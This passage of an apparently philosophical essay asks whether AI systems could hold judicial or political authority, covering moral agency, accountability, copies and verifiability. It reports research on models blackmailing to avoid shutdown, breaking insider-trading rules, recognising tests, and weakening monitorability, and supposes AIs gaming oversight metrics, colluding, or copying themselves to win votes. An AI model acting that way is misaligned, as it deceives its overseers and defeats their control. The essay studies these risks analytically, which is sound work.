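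The next experiment used training examples that were less like the test. In them, a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Although the examples contained nothing about an AI acting on its own, they brought misconduct close to zero with about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of temptation examples. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), misconduct was 19 percent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

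We would expect this if the models had learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts. A person who understands why blackmail is wrong can apply that understanding both when advising a friend and when tempted herself. But it is less clear what the models learned. The "reasons" in the training examples were explanations addressed to a user, and a model could learn to produce them without basing its choices on them. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. We would doubt a person's honesty if it depended on the name others called her. Perhaps the training taught the model how a good character called Claude behaves, and the model doesn't always play that character.

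Other evidence on how far such lessons carry over is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

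These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers had already defined and could measure, whereas character is supposed to guide conduct where nobody has defined the fault in advance. A tribunal would need an AI that avoided kinds of unfairness its makers had not thought of. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that training can sometimes carry over to new situations in this way, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that nobody can yet rely on this.

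The security incidents that Anthropic attributed to motivated reasoning are stronger evidence that the models are untrustworthy than that they cannot be moved by moral reasons. Humans also engage in motivated reasoning, and a judge who invents a justification for the ruling she wanted is still a moral agent, though a bad one. Both issues matter under Adams's theory, which requires commanders to be reliable and to act for the right reasons.

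### Revising one's own aims

In May 2024 the political theorist Toni Erskine argued that machines lacked the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires, meaning the ability to reflect on one's own aims and revise them. In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) describes moral agents as able to deliberate, understand the likely consequences of their actions, evaluate their reasons and act on the result. Such agents need not be good or even human. She thinks that states and some other organisations qualify, and she criticises theorists who tie a state's agency to whether it has something like a consciousness. Her case against machines therefore concerns what they could do, and she said that people would have to reassess it as the technology developed.

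She was writing about systems such as ChatGPT and an armed robotic sentry that South Korea had tested on its border with the North, and she thought it should be uncontroversial that none of them was a moral agent. That claim is more open to argument now. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues published, a model has the goal of serving American interests, and an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down. The model considers using Kyle's affair against him, rejects this as manipulative, and decides that the company is entitled to change its priorities even though this conflicts with the model's goal. On the face of it, the model has evaluated an aim and given it up for a reason.

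But the model relied on values acquired in training when it gave up an aim that someone had just assigned to it. Erskine's condition seems to require that those values be open to revision too. A model can criticise its values in conversation, but the conversation ordinarily leaves its parameters unchanged, so the next user gets a model with the same values. By contrast, a judge who concludes that she has been too harsh will be more lenient next year. An AI that kept its conclusions and acted on them would come closer to satisfying Erskine's condition, but it would also be harder to predict.

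Developers have an obvious reason to limit this kind of freedom. *Governing AI through character* points out that Anthropic's texts allow Claude some open-minded disagreement but treat other disagreement as misalignment, and the company decides which is which. The instructions that produced the most effective temptation examples in *Teaching Claude Why* were a compromise. They told the model to argue loudly against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans.

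That is a sensible way to train an assistant, and human judges accept something similar when they apply laws they dislike. It would also suit an AI that had to act in the public's name. But an AI with authority in its own right would sometimes have to make the final decision, so a model that had fully absorbed these instructions would presumably decline such authority.

### Values that somebody else designed

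Because the company that trains an AI chooses its values, some people conclude that the AI could never act on values of its own. On this view, if the AI rules that a man may keep £2,000 he owes because repayment would be cruel, the mercy is the company's. The objection applies however well the AI reasons. If a hypnotist made someone generous, she might offer excellent reasons for every gift, and we would still hesitate to give her the credit.

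The usual reply is that nobody chooses their first values. Parents teach children to be kind and honest before the children can judge whether those values are worth having, and adults who keep them still act on values of their own. If they didn't, no human would be a moral agent. So the fact that an AI's values came from someone else doesn't by itself show that they aren't its own.

Defenders of the objection can say that raising a child differs from designing an AI. Parents have only rough control over their children's values. Children also learn from friends, teachers and books, and many grow up to reject what they heard at home. A developer can test a model, find that it isn't merciful enough, and retrain it until it is.

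Shaping an AI's character differs less from raising a child than it seems to. A language model learns from a huge range of human writing before its developer tries to shape its character, and the developer often fails to get what it wants, as Lindsey's assessment shows. Nor does precise control seem to prevent a trait from being someone's own. Even if parents used gene editing to give their daughter a strong disposition to be compassionate, her compassion would be her own once she had grown up, thought about it, met people who despised it and decided that they were wrong.

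Suppose instead that her parents could still edit her at forty, and did so whenever she reached a conclusion they disliked. It would then be hard to treat her rulings as her own, even when they left her alone. This version of the objection is better because it concerns continuing control rather than origins. It applies to an AI whose developer can retrain it for deciding cases in ways the developer dislikes, but it would not apply if the law removed that power or let the developer use it only to correct faults that an independent body had identified. The same safeguard would help with the worry that a company might design an AI's values to serve the company's own interests.

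Removing that control would also stop people from using retraining to correct an AI whose values turn out to be bad. The daughter's freedom from her parents is tolerable partly because one cruel adult can do only limited damage.

### Staying the same agent

If the man comes back in a month to ask why he lost, the tribunal needs to be able to say which agent decided his case. This is harder with a language model, because the same model can behave very differently depending on its instructions, its tools and its "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Libert and colleagues report that in a test where an AI trader could profit from inside information, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 percent of runs at a temperature of zero and in 53.3 percent at 0.6. One could not say whether such a trader was honest without also giving its temperature. Claude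 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every setting, so this kind of instability isn't inevitable.

A related difficulty, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint. A human judge can also argue for a position she rejects, but people who know her can usually tell when she is giving her own view.

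The law could partly settle who the judge is by defining it as a particular version of a model, with fixed settings and a record of its past cases. Changing any of these would create a new judge. Claimants would then have an identifiable judge to complain to, and voters would have one to elect. Because the judge would be the whole arrangement and not just the model, people would learn little about it from a study of the model under different settings.

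### Whether competence is enough

A simpler approach is to ask only whether an AI reliably does what a moral agent would do. Kilov and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Someone could hold that authority requires nothing more, and that debates about inner understanding don't matter to the people who live with the AI's rulings. Nobody can inspect another person's understanding directly, so we trust a judge's grasp of fairness because of what she says and does.

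*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts this weaker sense of competence with a stronger one that current models lack, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Darwall's account would require more than the weaker sense, because a claimant must be able to make demands of the judge and get answers from it.

Much depends on how widely we define functional competence. If it means only giving the right answers to past cases, it isn't enough, because the drum of numbered balls also had a good record. If it also includes handling new kinds of case, changing a ruling when someone offers a good reason, resisting a bad one, and acting well when that is difficult, it is hard to say what understanding would add apart from consciousness. This wider competence would probably satisfy Raz, and might satisfy Darwall if it included admitting mistakes and making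 amends, but would not satisfy Himma.

### Evidence when the answers are in the training text

Models have read nearly every famous moral dilemma, together with what philosophers say about it. This doesn't show that they lack understanding, since students also learn ethics from books. It does mean that a correct answer tells us very little. Suppose you think it equally likely that a model understands fairness and that it only imitates people who do. If a model with understanding would answer a textbook question correctly 95 times in 100, and an imitator 90 times in 100, a correct answer should raise your confidence in its understanding only from 50 to 51 percent. If the question is so unfamiliar that the imitator would get it right just 20 times in 100, a correct answer should raise your confidence to 83 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

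May and colleagues therefore want new questions that models can't have seen and for which the expected answer is misleading. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model might condemn this as incest simply because the wording resembles other cases of incest. They also want each question asked in several versions and formats. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes to generate such cases in bulk and check whether a model still identifies the same moral features when irrelevant details change. This avoids using another model to mark the answers, which would assume that the marking model already has the competence being tested.

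The most useful test for the tribunal might involve a benefit that parliament created after the model's training ended. Researchers could have the model rule on invented claims under the new law, changing one fact at a time. The model would show good evidence of moral agency if its rulings changed with hardship but not with spelling, if the reasons it gave in one case predicted its rulings in others, and if it yielded to good arguments but not to flattery. The evidence would be stronger if the model then acted on the same reasons in a task where doing so meant failing to reach a goal. It would count against moral agency if the model sided with whoever spoke last, or stopped ruling fairly when given a different name.

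What a model writes about its own reasoning deserves less weight. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, so a growing share of what determines a ruling may never appear in the text. Researchers would have to look inside. If the same internal representation of the man's hardship affected the ruling however he described it, and suppressing that representation removed the effect, the model would be responding to his hardship and not to particular words. If they found instead that the model was working out which ruling its examiners wanted, a perfect score would count for very little. (Models that can tell when someone is testing them also make it harder to know whether an AI has earned authority.)

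## Whether an AI could be held to account

An AI that understood moral reasons would still decide some cases wrongly. Suppose the AI on the benefits tribunal orders a disabled woman to repay £2,000 that she doesn't owe. She will want to know how this happened, argue with whoever did it, and see something change. These wishes match the three parts of accountability in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Officials are accountable to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman, if they must explain and justify their conduct to it, it can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences. Publishing information isn't enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. People can also control a machine without asking it to justify anything, so control alone doesn't make it accountable.

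### Explaining a decision and answering for it

In one respect, an AI official would be easier to inspect than a human one. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) describes a proposal to fit robots with an "ethical black box" that would record what a robot sensed and its internal state, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision after an accident. A human judge can't be fitted with such a device. If the tribunal's AI keeps no such record, or its developer won't release it, that is a practical failure that a new law could fix.

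Investigators might also have the record but be unable to follow it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) distinguishes reasoning that people can't follow because they lack the tools from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access. Better tools might solve the first problem. The second would make it impossible in principle to hold an AI to account, but only if the AI needed such reasoning to do its job, and deciding disability appeals seldom requires it.

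The second part of accountability requires an AI to be able to take part in an argument about its own conduct. List borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's word "conversable" for agents that people can challenge with reasons. A language model can already discuss a ruling with the woman, but its explanation may be inaccurate, and it may admit the mistake at the hearing and repeat it the next day. Both are practical failures. Whether an AI could have a moral duty to answer her depends on whether it could be a moral agent. A legal duty requires less, and companies already have many legal duties.

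Rost applies Bovens's three parts to central banks, which publish minutes, send their leaders to testify before legislators, and can lose those leaders when their terms end. A bank that explains itself badly may still face tough questions, but Rost argues that under a superintelligent authority all three checks would fail together, because each relies on overseers who can judge the authority's performance for themselves. Whether weaker overseers can judge a stronger system is a separate problem. Rost adds that there is no equivalent to replacing personnel when the official isn't a person. That seems wrong, since a government can stop using one model and install another, and Rost's own description of a limited superintelligent authority gives humans the power to replace it. Replacing a model may not achieve what dismissing a person does, though.

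### What consequences are for

Bovens counts the possibility of consequences as part of accountability, but he interprets "consequences" broadly. An ombudsman who can't fine anyone may still get a claimant's money back. Forums can also block decisions, embarrass officials in public or reward them. For an AI official, it helps to separate consequences that put things right from those that discourage future wrongs.

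| Consequence | What it puts right | When it might deter an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the ruling | The woman keeps her £2,000 | If the AI wants its rulings to stand |
| Removal from office | The AI decides no more appeals | If it wants to go on deciding them |
| Retraining | Later rulings avoid the mistake | If it wants to keep its present values |
| Loss of money or computing power | The money can compensate claimants | If it needs these for its aims |
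| Narrower powers | It keeps only the cases it decides well | If it wants wider powers |
| Public condemnation | The woman hears officially that she was wronged | If it cares what people think of it |

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law will have to deter AIs directly, whether or not they are conscious. An AI that has goals will refrain from a harmful act if it can foresee that the penalty would set back those goals by more than the act would advance them. Penalties on humans alone would leave too much harm undeterred. They point out that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, a law that could punish only Wal-Mart would be perverse, because the employee could most easily have prevented the rampage.

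Maritime law offers an old precedent for legal action against a thing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes how courts can arrest a ship and hear a case against it in its own name. If the owners don't appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. The paper suggests that courts could similarly seize the working capital of an AI that had outlived its owner, or "arrest" its software. This would compensate victims, but it covers only the third part of accountability. A ship can't explain why it caused damage, and nobody thinks it has authority just because a court can arrest it.

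The threat of removal can also make an AI harder to correct. It deters only an AI that minds losing its post, and such an AI has a reason to hide its mistakes. In an Anthropic test with a fictional scenario, models facing shutdown often resorted to blackmail. An AI that doesn't mind losing its post seems better for a tribunal because it wouldn't resist removal, even though the threat couldn't deter it. Deterrence may also fail if copies of an AI are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that penalties might then have to target the group's goal or whoever created the copies.

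Another purpose of accountability is to assign blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a machine can't be responsible because it can't suffer punishment. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, replies that we punish companies even though they can't feel it. But punishing a company usually affects people who can, such as managers who lose their jobs. Courtenage also mentions, and rejects, the view that holding offenders accountable aims to make them realise what they have done. On that view, fining an AI would not achieve the aim if the AI couldn't realise anything.

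Does authority require exposure to blame? When a human judge makes an honest mistake, a higher court reverses the ruling, and normally nobody punishes the judge. In many countries the claimant can't even sue her. Her authority depends on the chance of correction much more than on the chance of punishment. Blame matters when she has taken a bribe or ruled out of spite, because the claimant has then suffered contempt as well as an error. Bovens gives three main purposes for accountability: letting voters control officials, preventing abuse of power, and helping governments learn. Correction and deterrence can serve all of them. He adds that after a disaster a public hearing can also give victims a chance to voice their grievances and perpetrators a chance to show remorse. An AI that could not feel or mean remorse would leave that role to somebody else. (On Darwall's account, if commanders must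 themselves be answerable, an AI incapable of accepting blame could not hold authority at all.)

### One wrong ruling among a thousand copies

Suppose the tribunal runs a thousand copies of version 4 of a model, and each copy decides 20 appeals a day. Copy 617 orders the woman to repay because it treats two hours' work on a good day as proof that she can hold a job. The copy shuts down that evening. After sixty working days, the developer replaces version 4 with version 5, and some months later her case reaches a higher court.

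The court needs to know where the mistake came from. It could give her file to a hundred fresh copies of version 4, which nobody can do with a human judge. If three of them make the same mistake, the cause was probably chance or something peculiar to copy 617 that day, such as a stray document in its memory. If 97 do, the fault lies in the model or in the department's instructions, and repeating the test with different instructions would help to show which. But the court can do this only if somebody has kept version 4 and its settings, so deleting a faulty model as a punishment would destroy the best evidence about what it had done.

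Suppose 97 copies make the mistake, new instructions don't help, and the misreading affects one appeal in 200. The thousand copies have then made 100 wrong rulings a day, or 6,000 over 60 days. A human judge with the same misunderstanding who decided five appeals a day would have made one or two in that time. So after reversing one ruling, the tribunal has to search for the other wrong ones.

Shutting down copy 617 would have achieved almost nothing, since the 999 others would have gone on making the same mistake. Removing the model would take away all thousand judges at once. If the tribunal has nothing to replace them with, officials may tolerate a bad model longer than they would a bad human judge. Running models from several developers would make the threat of removal more credible.

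Arbel and colleagues use two ideas of identity to settle who should answer. "Thin" identity links an AI's act to a human, such as the official who deployed it. "Thick" identity identifies the AI itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the AI that did wrong. The copies of version 4 are an easy case because they share a model, instructions and a task, so the law could treat them as one judge. Bostrom and Shulman compare related copies to the stages of one person's life. We hold people responsible for what they did years ago, and two copies may resemble each other more closely than a person resembles her younger self. Copies that kept separate memories for years would be harder to treat as one.

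Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Every official act would need the A-corp's digital certificate, so courts could trace the act to the A-corp, which would pay any penalties from its own assets. The researchers expect that AIs would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and that badly run A-corps would run out of money. The certificate would suit a tribunal well, but the rest of the scheme would not, because a tribunal shouldn't compete for money or have owners who profit from its rulings.

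Holding the humans involved to account raises what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The developer trained the model, the department wrote its instructions and the tribunal's president approved it, so each can blame the others. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the supposed gap in responsibility for AI comes down to this problem and to questions about collective agency. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem: hold the organisation liable as a whole, make its head answer for everyone, hold any member liable for everything, or judge each person by what they contributed. The first suits the woman's claim for money, because she needn't prove who made the mistake. The last is the fairest way to assign blame. Holding every member liable for everything would be unfair to a clerk who had only scanned her file.

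Version 5 inherits the work of reopening the 6,000 cases, just as a new minister must restore pensions that a predecessor wrongly cut. It may also inherit the misreading, which the court can check by giving it the woman's file. It is less clear whether it inherits the blame. If version 5 reads the law correctly, removing it as a punishment would deprive the tribunal of a judge that would have decided her case properly. But if every update erased the record of past mistakes, a developer could escape a bad reputation by renaming its model twice a year. The record should therefore stay with the tribunal and the developer, and count against their next candidate until tests show that the fault is gone.

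### One vote for each copy

Copying would cause similar trouble for an AI that answered to voters. Suppose the hundred farmers admit their AI to the association and elect it water master, on the understanding that members can vote it out. If every copy counts as a member, the AI could make a hundred copies of itself the night before the vote and win by 101 votes to 100, having created most of the forum that was supposed to judge it.

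Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one vote per person or regulate the creation of such minds. Giving one vote to each model would stop the water master from gaining votes by copying itself. It would also deny a separate vote to a copy that had spent ten years in another part of the valley and come to disagree with the rest. Limits on copying would let every member keep a vote, but they would give the state a power over reproduction that few people would accept if it applied to humans. Whichever rule the farmers chose, the AI couldn't reasonably insist that its copies were one agent for penalties and a hundred and one for voting, unless they had really diverged.

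### Whether states and companies are a precedent

Courts regularly hold organisations to account, which counts against the view that only humans can be accountable because only they can feel ashamed or go to prison. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law, and that in 2007 Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted that central government could be criminally liable.

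List explains why punishing individuals may not be enough. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible could have made up this shortfall in responsibility.

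A group can even make a decision that no member supports. Suppose a claimant must repay money only if the department overpaid her, she knew it, and she can afford to repay. Three human judges vote on each condition separately. The first judge thinks there was no overpayment, the second that she didn't know, and the third that she can't afford it, but each thinks the other two conditions are met. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the tribunal orders repayment, although all three judges think she shouldn't have to pay. List cites formal results of this kind to show that a group's views aren't simply the sum of its members' views. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he argues that organised groups can be responsible over and above their members.

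List thinks any agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. A well-run company can meet these conditions through its procedures and ethics committees, and he sees no reason why an AI could never meet them. He suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social.

The precedent shows that an accountable authority need not be an individual human, but not that it could do without humans, and the human requirement already allows for bodies made up of them. List admits that humans constitute a group but usually only cause an AI system to exist. A company can't act unless some of its people do, while an AI could go on issuing rulings after everyone who built it had died. Holding groups to account also works largely because their human members listen to the complaint,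 feel the shame and change the policy. List replies that what matters is whether the whole agent responds to reasons, however it does so. That is a good reply about correction, since a claimant whose arguments change the tribunal's practice has got what she needed from it. It works less well for blame, because people who condemn a company may really be addressing the people in it.

Courtenage gives another reason why human members matter. He compares a machine's design, which sets its goals and how it chooses, to the covert manipulation that excuses a person from responsibility. He argues that acting randomly wouldn't make the machine responsible, and neither would rewriting its own code, since the original design guides the changes. A company also has a design, in its founding documents, but its will includes the free will of its members. If a board's members come to care about rivers, for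 example, the board can decide that the founders were wrong about pollution. Courtenage concludes that companies can be responsible but that machines, as we now build them, cannot.

Courtenage's case depends on the claim that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total. Company rules shape a company's will only in part, so they don't excuse it. But a developer also chooses only some of a modern language model's values. Courtenage could answer that the rest come from training data and accident, not from anyone's free will. But he allows that a machine might be responsible if its design is loose enough, and he doesn't say how loose it must be. An AI that could revise its own values for good reasons would be a plausible candidate for responsibility.

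Even if he is right about every machine, manipulation excuses an agent from blame but not from correction. If a hypnotist had made a judge hate disabled people, she might be blameless, but a higher court would still reverse her rulings and somebody would remove her from the bench. The hypnotist would be to blame, as a manipulated AI's designers would be if they had intended the fault or been careless about it.

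### Who holds authority if an institution answers for the AI

List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability to a group closes the responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible. This seems right about blame. If a department paid a retired clerk to accept liability for all of its AI's mistakes, a woman harmed by one of them might be compensated, but the clerk would not have wronged her.

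If the tribunal's president answers for the AI's rulings and can set them aside whenever she disagrees, the AI is only her delegate. If instead only a higher court could reverse a ruling, on legal grounds, and only an independent panel could remove the AI, its position would closely resemble a human judge's. When a human judge makes a mistake, the state usually pays and another court corrects it, but until then the judge has the authority to decide.

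Such an AI could be accountable without bearing every consequence itself, because the wider institution would compensate claimants and correct mistakes. If it could also explain its rulings, respond to argument and take the blame when it ruled in bad faith, there would be little reason to deny that it held its office as a judge does. If it could do all of this except take the blame, its rulings could still bind the woman, but the authority would belong to the institution, whose human members would have to answer for choosing the AI and keeping it in office. A state could replace many of its judges with such AIs, but it would still need people to answer for them.

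## Whether people could tell that an AI had earned authority

Suppose the AI on the benefits tribunal meets every requirement for authority. It understands claimants, answers for its mistakes and holds its office under a fair law. The claimants might still have no way of knowing this, and it isn't obvious whether that would affect the AI's right to decide their cases.

People usually seem able to have authority without others knowing that they have it. A traffic officer who has left her uniform at home still has authority over the junction, though drivers who ignore her have a good excuse. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives an example that suggests a closer connection. A town uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables. The computer notifies each of them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders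 you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She can't prove she is a constable, and nobody can confirm it. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to give her authority and failed, because her authority over you consists partly in your knowing, or reasonably believing, that she has it.

The officer's case is different because a driver could ring the police station and ask. We can therefore accept Lazar's verdict if authority depends on what people could find out rather than what they happen to believe. Lazar requires only that a "reasonably competent" citizen could tell whether the right people hold power and use it in the right way. That may take much less than understanding every detail of a system.

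If Lazar is right, an AI would have to give people a way to check its merits before it could rightly fine them. Someone might reply that the constable does have authority and you merely have an excuse for ignoring her. On that view, an AI could rightly fine people who had no means of discovering its merits. Lazar's view seems better for rulers who punish, because the people fined could not tell such an AI from an impostor.

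Some grounds of authority are much easier to check than others. Anyone can look up whether an AI won an election or was appointed by parliament, but it is much harder to find out whether it judges well or would still be honest if nobody could remove it.

### Raz's knowability condition

Raz's service conception has a similar requirement. People must be able to discover, by reasonable inquiry, that they would do better by following the authority and that the matter isn't one they should decide for themselves. He thinks their belief in its authority would be "haphazard" without reliable grounds. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) gives three reasons to doubt that people can meet this condition even with human authorities.

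Placani distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means acting as if it were true because there is good reason to. In an example Placani takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes that a tall ladder is steady but won't act on that belief until she has checked. Raz's test can show the hundred farmers that they would do better if they treated the AI's quotas as binding. Placani argues that this gives them a reason to act as if the AI had authority, but not a reason to believe that it does.

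A Razian can answer that to have authority is to pass Raz's tests, apart from some exceptions he admits, so anyone who knows that an AI passes them knows that it has authority. Placani's gap appears only if authority requires something more, as Darwall thinks. The gap is therefore an objection to Raz's tests, not to people's ability to find out whether an AI passes them.

Placani also argues that people can't always compare the value of getting things right with the value of deciding for themselves. Raz concedes that in such cases it may be undetermined whether someone is subject to authority at all. A more accurate AI wouldn't necessarily help. If the farmers have no idea how to weigh accuracy against settling their shares together, they will still have no idea how to do so after the AI's average error falls from 1 unit to half a unit.

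The remaining problem is that people need a standard of good action to judge whether an authority helps them act well. Raz calls this standard "right reason" but never fully explains it, and people with different values will disagree about what it requires. The farmers can measure the water level, but no instrument can measure whether a prison sentence was just. Placani adds that Raz wants people to keep assessing an authority while no longer acting on the reasons it has already weighed. Farmers who had followed the quotas for thirty years might no longer have their own estimates to compare with the quotas.

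### Marking the work of a better judge

This last problem is worse when the AI has better judgement than its subjects. Suppose a retired judge checks the tribunal's rulings by deciding the same 100 cases herself, and that she gets 90 right, the AI gets 99 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in about 89 cases. The AI will be right in about ten of the 11 where they disagree, but all 11 will look to the judge like the AI's mistakes.

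A second AI that copied all her opinions, including the wrong ones, would get a perfect score from her but give worse rulings than the first. She could use her method to rule out a bad system, but not to distinguish an excellent one from one that just repeated her opinions.

She would do better to read the AI's reasons, because she might see that she had overlooked something. This would work as long as she could follow them.

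### Rost on rulers and ruled who think alike

Rost argued in April 2026 that theorists of government assume a rough "cognitive comparability" between rulers and ruled. Rawls expects that citizens can follow the justifications for political power, Philip Pettit that they can tell when a government interferes arbitrarily, and Raz that they can assess an authority's record. Theorists didn't have to state the assumption because every ruler so far has been human.

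To test the assumption, Rost imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution. A constitution limits the AI to one area, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Humans can override the AI and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost also supposes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He assesses this arrangement on six dimensions, after applying each one to a human institution.

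| Dimension | What it asks | Human example | Rost's finding for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the arrangement satisfy a defensible account of the right to rule? | A US court let judges consult a secret risk score when sentencing, but not treat it as decisive | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must the ruler explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Depends largely on technical progress |
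| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, whose powers lasted six months | Depends on technical progress, though this is open to dispute |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
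| Resilience | Can government carry on if the ruler fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

The four failures are structural, meaning they would persist however engineers built the system. Resilience fails because everything depends on one AI, so several AIs that checked each other might solve the problem. Subsidiarity fails because the limits on the AI's authority would gradually weaken. A legislature that saw the AI do one job well would give it another, an emergency would lead it to exceed its mandate, and hard problems would cross constitutional boundaries. Each extension might be sensible and lawful, yet together they could leave humans with little to decide. Independent courts might be able to enforce the limits.

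Rost thinks the other two failures require new normative theory. If nobody can follow a ruler's reasoning, it is unclear what it would mean to justify a decision to the public. Pettit's idea of freedom raises a similar problem, because it counts people as unfree if someone has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if the holder is kind and never uses it. The usual remedy is to reform the office that gives an official this power. But if the power comes from the gap in ability, changing the office won't remove it. It is also hard to say how people could contest the decisions of a ruler that greatly outperforms them at everything, including argument.

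One objection is that a framework taken from democratic theory was bound to condemn such a ruler. Rost replies that the framework gives mixed results for human institutions, so it isn't rigged. That is a fair answer to a charge of general bias. But Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the ruler well enough for the usual checks to work, so those checks fail almost by definition. The paper leaves open which jobs would take an AI past that point. An AI much cleverer than every human might decide most disability appeals in a way that any careful reader could follow, just as a mathematician can add up a restaurant bill in a way that any diner can check.

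People also rely on many experts whose work they can't follow. Few voters could assess a central bank's model of the economy, and few passengers could check an aircraft's design. But voters can see whether prices are rising, legislators have economists on their staff, and economists outside the bank would be glad to expose a mistake. Citizens therefore don't need to match a ruler's ability themselves, as long as someone with no stake in defending the ruler can. An AI more capable than every human would be the first ruler that no independent person could check in this way.

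### Track records

The service conception seems to avoid this problem, because people can judge an authority by its results without understanding its reasoning. How much they can learn from its record depends on how often the AI makes the decision. To be 95 percent confident that an AI goes seriously wrong in fewer than one decision in 20, people would need to see about 59 decisions in a row without a serious error. A tribunal that decides 20,000 appeals a day would decide 59 in minutes, though checking them would take longer. An AI that decided once a decade whether to go to war would take 590 years to make that many decisions.

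The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise an error afterwards and that the AI will keep behaving as it has. Updating the AI or giving it more authority could break the second assumption. How an AI behaved while people could remove it is weaker evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't.

Rost adds two reasons why a very capable ruler's success would be hard to judge. Its decisions change the world, so nobody can observe what would have happened without them. It could also anticipate how people would measure its success and influence the measurements. If the tribunal's overseers counted complaints, for example, the AI could improve its record by talking claimants out of complaining. Choosing a better measure might not help, because the AI may understand better than anyone else how each measure can fail to reflect what people care about.

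### Rival AIs

A second AI, from a different developer, could look for mistakes in the first one's rulings. Checking a reported mistake is often easier than finding one. If the second AI reports that the first overlooked a doctor's letter, a human can open the file and read the letter. This could let people supervise a system more capable than they are.

The rivals would need to make different mistakes. Suppose each misses one serious problem in 100. If their oversights are unrelated, both will miss only one problem in 10,000. If the second also misses half of the problems the first misses, both will miss one in 200. Models that learned from much the same text may well miss many of the same problems. They might also collude, and the evidence in the file would not settle a disagreement between them over values.

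Developers already use AIs to check one another. Typically, one advanced model reviews another's actions and the text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

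### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can be written so exactly that a simple program can check every step. People then have to trust only the program and their own reading of what the proof shows, even if they could never have found the proof themselves. The farmers' AI could prove that its quotas never total more than 1,000 units or leave any farm with less than eight. A tax authority could ask for proof that a pay rise would never reduce anyone's take-home pay.

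But no proof could show that the aquifer yields 1,000 units, or that eight units is a fair minimum. Somebody also has to turn what people want into a precise statement, and no amount of checking the proof would reveal a mistake in that statement. For example, "unable to work" has no definition exact enough for a program to prove that the tribunal applied it fairly.

Perfect verification would also leave much less need for authority. If the farmers could verify that each quota was right, they would no longer be deferring to the AI's judgement, and the AI would be closer to an adviser who always gave evidence. It might still help coordinate them where several quotas would work equally well.

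All three substitutes work best for frequent decisions with visible results, or for rules that someone can state exactly. They work worst for rare, irreversible decisions about what matters most, including many of the high-stakes decisions Adelstein would eventually hand over to AIs.

### How well people can assess current systems

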